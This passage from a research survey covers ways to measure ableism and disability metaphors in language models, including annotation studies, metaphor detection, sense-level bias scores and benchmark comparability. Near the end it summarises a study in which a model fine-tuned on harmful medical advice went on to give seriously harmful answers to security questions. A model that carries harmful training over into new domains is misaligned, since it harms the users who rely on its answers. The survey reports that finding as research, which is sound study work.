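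In the first study, 110 disabled people with some training in diversity or disability issues read the story about their own group. They marked the phrases they found ableist, explained why and suggested corrections. The researchers made a single "human" annotation for each story from the points that at least two people had raised for similar reasons. GPT-4o drafted the combined explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited them against the participants' own words.

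In the second study, just over 100 disabled people compared the human annotation with one that GPT-4o had produced alone. The researchers let them believe that both came from AI. Participants agreed with individual points about equally often in both, 72.3 percent of the time on average. When they chose between the two overall, 43.9 percent preferred GPT-4o's, 23.4 percent preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference.

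Participants liked GPT-4o's plain, consistent style. Many found the human annotation more perceptive about disabled people's experience, but also wordy, and complained that its corrections didn't always match its explanations. These faults are expected in a text assembled from many people's comments. A single skilled editor might have avoided them, so the result does not show that GPT-4o is better than a good human editor.

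Some participants thought GPT-4o changed too much. One objected that it had removed a character's Deafness and made the story less nuanced. Another said that diluting the language of mental illness was itself ableist, because it played down what people go through.

The study has limited bearing on metaphors, since the stories were about disabled characters and the researchers did not look at figurative uses separately. They had also selected every story because it contained ableism, so they could not measure how often GPT-4o would flag a harmless text. One hint that it might do so often is that its annotations were often inconsistent and "overly critical" when the researchers first tried giving it published guides to anti-ableist language. Such guides are the obvious way to teach a model to look for "tone-deaf" and "blind spot", but a model that applied them too strictly might also object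 to "blind chance".

Correcting metaphors should be easier than finding the ones that need correcting. An editor can change "The board was blind to the risk" to "The board missed the risk" and lose little except the figure of speech. Smith and colleagues give an example that an editor can hardly fix, telling a disabled person "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee", because the compliment depends on low expectations of disabled people.

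Models sometimes make larger changes. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) told ten fairly small models to rewrite the *AUTALIC* sentences without changing their meaning. Among the seven models with usable results, sentiment rose by an average of about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who had written about a bad day might not recognise the rewritten version, even though it would score better on a sentiment test. One of the models, Mistral NeMo, tended to return a heading with nothing under it when the researchers asked it to write as an autistic person.

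A model can also judge ableism correctly but explain it poorly. According to Smith and colleagues, a study by Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha found that AI explanations of ableism were "cold and condescending". Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, later used 100 comments from the same dataset, 85 of them ableist. Eight models and 175 disabled people in the United States and India rated the comments for ableism from 0 to 10 and explained their ratings. The table gives the average ratings for the comments in English.

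| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra (India) | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim (India) | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata (India) | 4.01 | 1.18 |

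The four American models rated the ableist comments as worse than either group of people did. For the harmless comments, only Gemini gave a higher average than the American raters. These models therefore seem to have overrated the harm in ableist comments more than in harmless ones, though 15 harmless comments are too few to be sure. Phutane and Vashistha conclude that the Indian models underrated harm, but in these averages Nanda and Gajendra match the Indian raters almost exactly.

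The models' explanations contain errors that don't show up in their ratings. Airavata and Gajendra both flagged "Why can't you take a sitting job?", saying it implied that disabled people could not do a job or could not sit. According to Phutane and Vashistha, the comment is offensive because it dismisses pain or fatigue that can make even desk work difficult. A model could make the same kind of mistake with a metaphor, for example by flagging "the board was blind to the risk" as rude to the board.

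### Missed and false flags

A model that screens text for stigmatising language can miss a metaphor that stigmatises people or flag a use that harms nobody. The first error is likely with "a schizophrenic policy". Part of Llama-3's defence of the chess sentence was that it was not about autistic people, and the same reasoning would let this phrase through because it describes a policy. This example is hypothetical, because none of these studies tested whether models miss disability metaphors.

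*Beyond Keywords* documents the second error. Models in the study often flagged "aspie", an informal word for someone with Asperger's syndrome, even when autistic people used it to describe themselves. Models could easily make a similar error with "crippled". Quirk and Rice advise non-disabled people not to use the word, but note that many disabled people have reclaimed it. Whether a flag is an error then depends on who is writing, which a model often cannot determine.

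A missed metaphor may bother a disabled reader, but there is little direct evidence that conventional metaphors worsen attitudes. A false flag may remove a disabled person's post about their own life, which is plainly harmful, so an automatic moderator should probably let doubtful metaphors through. A writing assistant can flag more of them because the writer can ignore its advice. Participants in the study by Smith and colleagues wanted this kind of help, with several possible corrections and a clear statement that judgements of ableism are subjective.

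### Outside English

Phutane and Vashistha also translated their 100 comments into Hindi. The American models generally rated the comments less harmful in Hindi than in English, while ratings by disabled people in India did not differ significantly between the languages. One comment praised a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see". GPT-4o gave it 7.67 for ableism in English and 2.67 in formal Hindi.

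Translation may account for some of the difference. The American models rated "What is wrong with you?" as highly toxic in English, but Gemini treated the Hindi version as an ordinary question about someone's condition. People in the two countries also disagreed about some comments in English. Disabled people in the United States gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an average ableism rating of 5.28. Those in India gave it 1.63, and many of them took such remarks as encouragement. A model with one threshold for everyone would misjudge such comments for one of these groups.

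Kim and colleagues make a related point about French, where the government uses the equivalent of "handicapped", a word that is offensive in English. They argue that anyone extending their test to another language should start from the views of disabled people who speak it, because translated labels would carry over English norms. A list of metaphors would also need to start from those views, since an idiom may not exist in another language or may not be offensive there. Neither study looked at metaphors in Hindi or French, although the annotators for *Psychiatry on Twitter* had found many misused schizophrenia terms in French tweets.

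## How metaphorical use could be measured

"The board was blind to the risk" is a criticism, so a low sentiment score for it is correct and does not show prejudice. Replacing the adjective, as Venkit and colleagues did with sentences about a neighbour, doesn't provide a useful comparison here, because "The board was tall to the risk" means nothing and "The board was alert to the risk" is praise.

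Researchers could compare the metaphor with a plain paraphrase. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores "blind to the risk" at −0.6 and "unaware of the risk" at −0.4. The classifier might be scoring "blind" negatively wherever it appears. The lower score might also be correct, since "blind to" suggests that someone should have noticed the risk, which makes it a harsher criticism.

More classifiers would not solve this. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), which covers online discussion of social groups, combines VADER, TextBlob and a neural network called Stanza, because labels from a single model are noisy and carry biases from its training material. Combining tools is a sensible precaution against noise, but if all three correctly labeled the board sentence negative, we would still not know how a model treats blind people.

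Researchers therefore need to measure stigma by something other than tone, such as how often a model uses these metaphors or whether the metaphors affect its judgements of disabled people. For either measure, they first have to distinguish metaphorical uses of the terms from literal ones.

### Separating the uses

People can sort metaphorical from literal uses by hand, usually with a three-step procedure that compares a word's meaning in a sentence with its more basic meaning, or with a later version called MIPVU. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the published agreement between annotators as 0.56 to 0.70 for the original procedure and 0.74 to 0.88 for MIPVU.

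Those annotators had to judge every word in a text. Some older research on illness words suggests that judging one word from a known list is easier. *Figurative Usage Detection of Symptom Words to Improve Personal Health Mention Detection* (2019) reports that two people labelled a sample of about 200 tweets containing "cough" or "breath" as literal or figurative. They agreed on 94 percent of the tweets, and both called more than half figurative. Most disability terms should be about as easy to label. Few readers would have trouble telling that "blind" is literal in "the blind accountant" and figurative in "the blind board", though they might well disagree about "disabled account" and "you idiot".

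The tweet researchers wanted to track disease. A program that counts tweets containing "cold" will go wrong on the remark that when Paris sneezes, Europe catches cold. To detect such uses, the 2019 study collected words related to the literal sense of each symptom word and measured how similar the rest of the tweet was to them. Low similarity meant a figurative use. On the hand-labelled tweets, this detector had an F-score of 76 percent. (An F-score combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items that the program finds.)

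The researchers then used the detector to help a second program find tweets in which people reported a real illness. When the program used the detector's output as one input among several, its average F-score rose by 2.21 percentage points, from 49.3 to 51.5. When they instead discarded every tweet that the detector labeled figurative, the F-score fell by 4.78 points. In a disability bias test, filtering out metaphors with a mediocre detector would also remove many literal sentences about disabled people.

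In *A Novel Approach to Train Diverse Types of Language Models* (2022), Khan, Razzak and colleagues used a larger collection of 15,742 tweets about ten illnesses and symptoms. Of these, 4,192 were figurative, such as "I nearly had a stroke readin this". The number of figurative tweets ranged from 92 for "Alzheimer's" to 1,060 for "heart attack". Their best model had an F-score of 93.7 percent, but this does not show how well it recognised figurative language, because they had merged the figurative tweets and all the others that reported no illness into one category.

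Researchers can mistake jokes for health reports. In *Incorporating Emotions into Health Mention Classification Task on Social Media*, Aduragba, Yu and Cristea (2022) present as a genuine health report an example in which someone wrapping gifts will "rapidly develop Parkinson's in both of my hands". They conclude that the writer has Parkinson's disease, but the writer is almost certainly joking about being clumsy. A bias test that made the same mistake would count a joke about a disability as a disabled person's account of their own life.

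Labelling dictionary senses instead of sentences would save much of this work. Maudslay and Teufel argue that a conventional metaphor is a property of a word's sense, so once people have labelled one sense of "blind" metaphorical, every use of that sense is metaphorical too. They found that an older detector, MelBERT, gave inconsistent labels 31.8 percent of the time among senses that occurred more than once. For example, it labelled "adopted" metaphorical when someone adopted a principle and literal when a government adopted a feed grain programme.

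Their own system splits the problem in two:

*P*(metaphor | sentence) = sum over senses *s* of *P*(metaphor | *s*) × *P*(*s* | sentence)

If a program is 90 percent sure that "blind" in "The regulator was blind to the fraud" means "unwilling to notice", which is a metaphor, and 10 percent sure that it means "unable to see", which is not, the probability of metaphor is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This approach detected conventional metaphors only slightly better than MelBERT, with an F-score of 0.659 against 0.626. It could work better for disability terms, because the list of words is short enough for people to label every sense by hand, and the program would only have to identify the sense. *Cross-Dataset Stability of Expert-Informed Skill Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Chinese Metaphor Identification* (2026) mentions a similar system, ContrastWSD, which combines information about senses with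 a test of how far a word's meaning in context differs from its basic one. None of this helps with new metaphors, such as bell hooks's "emotional cripples", which have no dictionary sense.

A language model can also compare two uses directly. Camboim de Sá, Pruski and Da Silveira (2024), in *Semantic Change Characterization with LLMs using Rhetorics*, told models to join both uses in one sentence and treat a bad pun as a sign that the senses differ. "He lost his keys and his temper" and "The accountant was blind from birth and the board to the risk" are both puns of this kind. Another of their prompts asks which use is more favourable, using sentences like "I'd rather have a terrific presentation than a terrific storm".

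### How well language models find metaphors

Fuoli and colleagues tested ten language models on a hard version of the task, marking every metaphor in 94 complete film reviews. GPT-4.1 mini did best, with a median F-score of 0.79 after extra training on hand-marked reviews. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.76 when the prompt included examples with explanations, and 0.73 with instructions alone. Newer models may well do better.

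The trained model often missed highly conventional metaphors, such as "the very near future". The model and the human annotators also disagreed about words of sight applied to thought, such as "examining" a concept, with each marking some as metaphors that the other did not. "Blind spot" and "blind to" are both conventional and about sight, so a model asked to mark every metaphor in a document could easily miss them. Searching for "blind" first and then asking the model about each match would avoid most of these misses.

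Models do very well at telling whether short, isolated sentences are literal or metaphorical. Li, Andersen and Lewis (*The Geometry of Metaphor*, 2026) gave eight models four labelled examples and then asked them to classify sentences such as "The welcome is warm". The best accuracy was 0.93. These sentences are much simpler than ordinary prose, and the researchers dropped a set based on verbs because the models classified it too poorly for it to be used in the rest of the study.

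A correct label does not prove that a model understands the metaphor. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona, 2025) tested comprehension and found that sentence length and overlapping words affected the results more than metaphor did. A model could label "blind to the risk" correctly just because "blind to" is nearly always figurative. This shortcut would do little harm when counting metaphors, though it would mislabel "She has been blind to the colour red since birth" as figurative.

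Some metaphors are also too faded for a yes or no answer. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) measured dehumanising metaphors for immigrants, such as people "pouring into" a country, in 400,000 tweets. To check their method, they had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets. Agreement was 0.32, compared with 0.67 between two of the researchers in a pilot. They recorded the share of people who saw a metaphor in each tweet instead of forcing a yes or no decision. The same approach would suit words like "dumb", whose literal sense many readers no longer think of.

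### Bias in one sense of a word

*Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) introduced ways to measure bias separately for each sense of a word. It covered race, nationality and gender but no disability terms, though the same methods could apply to "blind".

They began with sense embeddings, which store a separate list of numbers for each dictionary sense. "Black" has one list for the colour and another for the race. To see what a test would find if it ignored senses, they averaged the lists:

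word = (sense 1 + sense 2 + … + sense *M*) / *M*

Every sense has equal weight here, however rare, whereas an ordinary word embedding blends the senses roughly in proportion to how often people use them.

Next, Zhou and colleagues compared words using an existing test that checks whether one set of words lies closer than another to certain attributes, such as "pleasant". Because a word can have several senses, they measured the similarity between two words by their closest pair of senses. A score of 0 means no difference between the two sets. For physical versus mental conditions, the ARES embeddings scored −0.12 when each word's senses were averaged and −0.77 when the senses were kept separate, so a researcher who tested only the averages would have seen very little bias.

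The example is not clear-cut, because a second collection, LMMS, showed bias in the opposite direction (+0.42 for words and +0.64 for senses). Choosing the closest pair also gives a word with many senses more chances of an extreme match, so the method may account for some of the increase.

For models that read whole sentences, Zhou and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences for each sense. "Black people are arrogant" and "Black people are friendly" test the racial sense, while "The black dress is ugly" and "The black dress is elegant" test the colour. They scored each sentence by how probable the model found its words:

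*L*(*S*) = average over the words in *S* of log *P*(word | *S*)

The bias score counts how often the stereotyped or unpleasant sentence of a pair has the higher *L*:

bias = 100 × (pairs in which that sentence scores higher / all pairs) − 50

If the model prefers it in 26 of 40 pairs, or 65%, the bias is 65 − 50 = 15. A model with no preference scores 0. The table gives some of the results for two sizes of BERT and of SenseBERT, a version of BERT further trained to recognise broad categories of word sense. The last two rows concern gender and use job words as nouns ("a talented engineer") or as verbs ("to engineer the bridge").

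| Sense | BERT, base | SenseBERT, base | BERT, large | SenseBERT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" as race | 10.19 | 14.81 | −17.59 | 0.00 |
| "Black" as colour | −6.64 | −2.96 | −8.88 | 9.84 |
| Job word as noun | 10.42 | 14.06 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Job word as verb | 12.89 | −3.74 | 0.22 | −15.44 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model can look unbiased at the word level and still be biased at the sense level. The verb scores for the large models seem to fit this conclusion, at 0.22 for BERT and −15.44 for SenseBERT. But SenseBERT is a different model, and its extra training may have created a bias that BERT didn't have.

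The smaller BERT is a better illustration because both figures come from the same model. It scored 10.19 for the race and −6.64 for the colour. Their equally weighted average is about 1.8, which would look like almost no bias. But the larger BERT scored −17.59 for the race, so the result depends heavily on the model.

The colour row also shows that a sense can have a score without reflecting prejudice against anyone, as when a model rates an ugly black dress as more likely than an elegant one. Likewise, a negative score for "blind" in "blind to the risk" would not show prejudice against blind people. Pairs such as "Blind people are careless" and "Blind people are careful" would come closer to measuring stigma, but they are literal and cannot show whether any bias came from the metaphors.

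### Counting a model's choices

The three measures below are proposals that draw partly on methods researchers have used for other purposes. The simplest would count how often a model uses a disability metaphor when a plain phrase would do.

Researchers could write openings that allow either, such as "The auditors had warned the directors three times, but the directors". One model might continue with "turned a blind eye" and another with "ignored them". The measure is

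metaphor rate = continuations with a disability metaphor / all continuations

Suppose a model writes ten continuations for each of 200 openings. If 240 of the 2,000 contain a disability metaphor, the rate is 0.12. If another 360 contain other metaphors, such as directors who "buried their heads in the sand", disability metaphors make up 40 percent of the total. This share helps distinguish a model that favors disability metaphors from one that uses many metaphors of all kinds. People could write continuations for the same openings, and if their rate is also 0.12, the model is reproducing ordinary usage.

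The metaphors would still be harmful if a model were only copying them. Robertson and colleagues argue that they contribute to stigma cumulatively, and a chatbot with many millions of users could repeat them far more often than any newspaper columnist.

Researchers could also adapt Zhou and colleagues' sentence pairs and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the metaphor and the paraphrase. This takes less computation because the model doesn't have to write anything, but it would probably favour idioms. After "turned a blind", the word "eye" is almost certain, which raises the average probability for the whole sentence. Counting metaphors in text the model writes avoids this problem and also works with chatbots whose probabilities aren't available.

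A metaphor rate measures exposure but can't show whether that exposure hurts anyone. It would count "blind spot" and "a schizophrenic policy" alike unless researchers reported them separately, and it would miss any metaphor not on their word list. A low rate might also reflect only a developer's instruction to avoid certain phrases.

### Closeness of the two senses inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers could measure how similarly it represents the literal and metaphorical senses. They would collect sentences of both kinds, record the numbers that the model computes for "blind" in each, and average them into a literal list *L* and a metaphorical list *M*. The cosine measures whether two lists point in the same direction:

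cos(*M*, *L*) = (*M* · *L*) / (|*M*| × |*L*|)

Here *M* · *L* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |*M*| is the length of *M*. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones 0. Because any two senses of one word are likely to have something in common, the figure needs a comparison word with a familiar metaphor and no social group attached, such as "cold" in "cold water" and "a cold welcome":

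excess closeness = cos(*M*, *L*) for "blind" − cos(*M*, *L*) for "cold"

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "blind" has *L* = (3, 4) and *M* = (4, 3), its cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If "cold" has *L* = (3, 4) and *M* = (5, 0), its cosine is 15/25, or 0.60. The excess closeness of "blind" is the difference, 0.36.

Researchers would need to match the literal and metaphorical sentences by topic. If all the literal ones were about people and all the metaphorical ones about companies, the cosine would mostly reflect that difference. Mendelsohn and Budak had a similar problem when they used the word "water" to look for water metaphors, which gave too much weight to tweets about migrants crossing an actual sea. They switched to sample sentences such as "they flood in". For "blind", researchers could keep the subject constant, as in "The director was blind from birth"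 and "The director was blind to the risk".

Findings by Li and colleagues suggest that such a measurement is feasible, at least in models with open weights. These models' internal representations of simple literal and metaphorical sentences formed largely separate groups. Much of the clearest information about metaphor was at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence, so a researcher who looked only at the word "blind" could miss it.

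The researchers also changed the models' internal numbers and checked how the output changed, which is stronger evidence than closeness alone. Normally, Llama 3.1 8B explained the "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery". After they pushed its numbers towards metaphor, the explanation became "extremely cold and unfriendly". With one method, these pushes turned between 26 and 52 percent of literal explanations metaphorical, depending on the model. Pushing towards literal meaning worked less often, at 3 to 28 percent.

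The pavement example is leakage produced on purpose, and it suggests a better version of the measure. Researchers could push a model in the same way while it explains "The accountant is blind", and record the smallest push that makes it describe the accountant as careless. If "blind" needs a much smaller push to switch senses than "cold" or "icy", the two senses of "blind" are unusually close in the model, and that closeness affects what it writes.

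Without such a test, closeness is hard to interpret. A metaphor works by comparison, so a model that accurately represents the meaning of "blind to the risk" should relate it to not seeing. High closeness might reflect that accuracy instead of contempt. Outsiders also can't apply the measure to the most widely used chatbots, because the companies don't release the models' internal numbers.

### Effects on later judgements

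A third measure would repeat the reader experiment described earlier with a model in place of the people. The model would read a business column with metaphors such as "deaf to warnings" and then rate a blind job applicant. In a separate conversation, it would rate the same applicant after reading the same column in plain words.

It should also rate an otherwise identical applicant with no stated disability, in case the metaphors make it harsher towards everyone:

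effect = (*B* after metaphor − *B* after plain wording) − (*N* after metaphor − *N* after plain wording)

*B* is the blind applicant's average rating, and *N* is the other applicant's. Suppose *B* is 68 out of 100 after the metaphors and 71 after the plain wording, while *N* is 74 and 75, respectively. The effect is −3 − (−1) = −2, which means the metaphors lowered the blind applicant's average rating by two points more than the other applicant's.

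Wording can change what models choose. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 82 models, given a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions, picked one option 4.3 percent of the time in one version and 68.8 percent in the other. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing the same odds as gains or as losses changed the kind of advice seven models gave in 36.8 percent of matched comparisons. The researchers ran each prompt three times and found that the difference between wordings was larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A test of disability metaphors would also need to compare the effect of wording with the variation between runs.

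Both studies changed the description of the decision itself. Here the metaphors would describe a company, and the decision would concern a person whom the column never mentions. Any effect is likely to be much smaller and could go in either direction. Mendelsohn and Budak cite an experiment in which Republicans became more opposed to immigrant detention centres after reading dehumanising metaphors. A model with heavy safety training might likewise rate the blind applicant higher after reading "deaf to warnings".

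Each plain sentence has to be exactly as negative as its metaphorical version, or the comparison fails. Researchers should have people rate both versions and keep only the pairs that match. A sentiment classifier would be the wrong tool because some classifiers score any sentence containing "blind" as more negative, so researchers would match it with a plain version that was too harsh.

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) distrust paraphrases because a paraphrase may change the meaning or tone as well as remove the metaphor. They were studying why a model trained on harmful advice in one field starts to give harmful answers in others. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice with the metaphors replaced by blanks, and another on the same advice with an equal number of random words blanked out.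 On security questions, 28.8 percent of the first copy's answers were seriously harmful, compared with 47.1 percent of the second's.

Random masking is an imperfect control because it will often hit words like "the". Metaphors are usually verbs, nouns and adjectives, so masking them removes more of the meaning, and the model may have learned less of the harmful advice simply because less of it was left. A better control would mask literal words of the same parts of speech. Masking would also be awkward in a prompt, since a column full of blanks would be strange to read before assessing a job applicant. For the applicant test, comparing each metaphor with several paraphrases would probably be more useful, because an effect that appears against all of them is unlikely to come from one badly chosen phrase.

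Hu and colleagues' result concerns training data, and a prompt test would not capture such effects. If a model's training data already contains "blind to the risk" a million times, one more column in the prompt may change nothing, even if those earlier uses affected the model. The test would also show no effect in a model that had learned to give all applicants the same rating, whatever it might write about them elsewhere. Because the test measures a model's attitudes, it would not detect a disabled reader's sense of being forgotten.

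### Who decides which uses count

Any trained annotator can judge whether "blind to the risk" is a metaphor, because that is a question about language. But blind people are best placed to judge whether the phrase belongs on a list of stigmatising ones.

*AUTALIC*'s annotation procedure is a partial model for measuring metaphorical use. Rizvi and colleagues randomly assigned three of their nine annotators to each sentence. At least three of the nine described themselves as neurodivergent, but some sentences may have had no neurodivergent annotator. Annotators who finished soon after their joint training session agreed more with the others. High agreement may therefore show that people remember the same instructions, and researchers shouldn't pursue it at the expense of real differences of opinion.

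Rizvi and colleagues released every individual label, so others can see how the labels differ. For metaphors, researchers could publish the share of disabled raters who object to each phrase, much as Mendelsohn and Budak recorded the share of people who saw a metaphor. If 70 percent of blind raters objected to "blind to the risk" and 5 percent to "blind review", a company could set a strict limit for its writing assistant and a looser one for its moderation system. Raters should also be able to remove phrases they think should not be tested, including phrases that non-disabled researchers were sure were offensive.

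## What including metaphors does to comparisons between groups and benchmarks

Robertson and colleagues conceded that counting metaphors would make scores harder to compare between tests and between disability and other social categories. How much either problem matters depends on which comparison someone wants to make.

### Four comparisons

People use bias scores to compare social groups, such as blind people and Muslims, or disability terms, such as "blind" and "who uses a wheelchair". They also compare models, and they compare results across benchmarks (standard tests that many researchers use) or across different years of the same benchmark.

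Adding metaphors to a bias test weakens comparisons between social groups most. English has few such metaphors for religions, so almost all the added sentences would use disability terms. The score for blind people would then cover both literal and metaphorical sentences, while the score for Muslims would cover only literal ones.

Including metaphors would also skew comparisons between disability terms. "Blind" would gain many metaphorical items and "with quadriplegia" almost none. Even "blind" and "deaf" would be hard to compare fairly. Metaphors with "deaf" are nearly all complaints, while those with "blind" include neutral or positive phrases such as "blind review" and "blind justice," which could make "blind" look milder than "deaf."

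Comparisons between models are much more reliable because every model gets the same items. If one model writes that the directors "turned a blind eye" and another that they "ignored the warnings", that is a real difference between the models. But the total score is harder to interpret, because a model can now score badly for how it describes either blind people or careless directors.

Adding metaphors to a test can make comparisons over time badly misleading, but researchers can prevent this. Suppose a company tests a model on literal sentences one year and on both literal and metaphorical sentences the next, and the sentiment gap grows from −0.04 to −0.15. The model may not have changed. The company could check by running the old model on the new test, if it still has the old model. Comparing two unrelated benchmarks is harder, whether or not they include metaphors.

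### A ranking that reverses

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen between groups. Suppose that on literal items the sentiment gap is −0.04 for "blind" and −0.10 for "Muslim", so the model seems more biased against Muslims. The researchers then add metaphorical items for "blind", with an average gap of −0.40, and give them 30 percent of the weight. They add none for "Muslim". If *w* is the weight of the metaphors, then

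combined gap = (1 − *w*) × literal gap + *w* × metaphorical gap

For "blind", this gives 0.7 × (−0.04) + 0.3 × (−0.40) = −0.148. "Muslim" stays at −0.10. The model now seems more biased against blind people than against Muslims, although no sentence about a blind person or a Muslim has changed.

The result depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight of metaphors for "blind" | Gap for "blind" | Gap for "Muslim" | Larger gap |
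|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.040 | −0.100 | "Muslim" |
| 10% | −0.076 | −0.100 | "Muslim" |
| 16.7% | −0.100 | −0.100 | Equal |
| 30% | −0.148 | −0.100 | "Blind" |
| 50% | −0.220 | −0.100 | "Blind" |

There is no obviously correct weight. Researchers could match the share of metaphors in ordinary text, but that share is probably much higher in a business newspaper than in a forum for blind people. They could give both kinds of item equal weight, which is simple but arbitrary. Weighting by harm would make the most sense, but nobody has measured how much harm the metaphors do. The metaphorical gap of −0.40 is also uncertain, because much of it may be fair criticism of the board. If it were −0.20, a weight of 30 percent would give "blind" a combined gap of −0.088, and the ranking would not reverse.

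The researchers also have to decide how to treat the missing metaphors for "Muslim", which the example leaves out. Counting them as a gap of zero, with the same 30 percent weight, would shrink the gap for "Muslim" to −0.07. The model would then look fairer to Muslims only because English has few such metaphors about them.

Even without metaphors, the ranking of two groups can depend on whether we compare their scores or their gaps from a baseline. In the 2021 test by Magee and colleagues, prompts with "Muslim" had an average score of 0.21 and prompts with "blind" 0.27, so the model output about Muslims was more negative. But prompts that named no religion averaged 0.23, while prompts that named no disability averaged 0.31. Measured against these baselines, "blind" did worse, with a gap of −0.04 compared with −0.02 for "Muslim".

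### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing for every group. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is what the test is meant to measure, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. The equation means that at a given true level *y* of *ξ*, scores have the same distribution in every group. In a bias test, *ξ* could be how negatively a model treats people in a group, and *X* the sentiment gap for that group.

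The combined score does not meet this condition. Suppose a model treats blind people and Muslims equally badly, with a literal gap of −0.10 for each. With the same metaphors and weight as before, the combined gap is 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × (−0.40) = −0.19 for "blind" but stays at −0.10 for "Muslim".

Subtracting the −0.12 that comes from the metaphors would not make the two scores comparable. If the developer halves both literal gaps to −0.05, the score for "Muslim" improves by 0.05 but the score for "blind" improves by only 0.035, because literal items make up 70 percent of that score. *Position* also describes a weaker condition, metric invariance, which lets groups' scores start from different points but requires them to respond equally strongly to the thing being measured. The combined score fails this condition too.

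There is a close parallel in hate speech detection. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models with HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. Of the templates that name a group, 421 have the same wording for all seven groups, including disabled people, and another 132 exist only for some groups. Most of the 132 test reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, or words that only look like slurs.

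One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors for Black people were on reclaimed slurs. When Wang and Song used only the shared templates, the model's excess error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Much of the apparent difference therefore came from items that only some groups had. Metaphors would have the same effect in a comparison of blind people and Muslims.

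However, shared items are not always enough. Another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Giving the model a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Wang and Song found that none of the four models clearly missed hate against disabled people more often than hate against other groups.

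The models in that study were the measuring instruments, as a sentiment classifier is in a bias test, and a classifier can break invariance in the same way. TextBlob scored a neighbour described as blind half a point lower than one described as tall. Removing the metaphors therefore eliminates one known reason why scores would mean different things for different groups, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining scores are comparable.

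### How well bias benchmarks agree

Losing comparability with other tests is a serious problem only if their results are comparable now. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should at least rank models in a similar order. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where scores on different benchmarks should converge to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call this kind of agreement convergent validity.

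Early studies tested whether bias inside a language system predicts bias in the programs people build with it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased and measured them with a common test, which compares how close words for men and women lie to words for subjects such as careers and family. They then used the embeddings in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the programs, and in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

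Some of the disagreement arose because the tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 newer models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, for bias involving gender, race and religion. Few of the correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics were significantly positive. One test compared how close groups were to pleasant and unpleasant words. When the researchers replaced these with non-toxic and toxic words, the test's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose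 from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race.

Small changes to a test can affect its results as much as its subject does. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of generated sentences that a classifier labeled negative rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that one internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same sentences. The correlation nearly disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the internal measure used a different set. Adding metaphors to a benchmark would be a larger change than either of these.

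More recent studies compare whole methods of testing chatbots. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models using *BBQ*'s questions, a language model as judge, and a sentiment test, matching the groups covered as closely as they could. For bias about nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on *BBQ*, second with the judge and third on sentiment. With only five models, some disagreement could be due to chance, and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was one of the models being ranked. Berrayana and colleagues recommend comparing models' ranks instead of their absolute scores, but in their own results, ranks do not seem very stable either.

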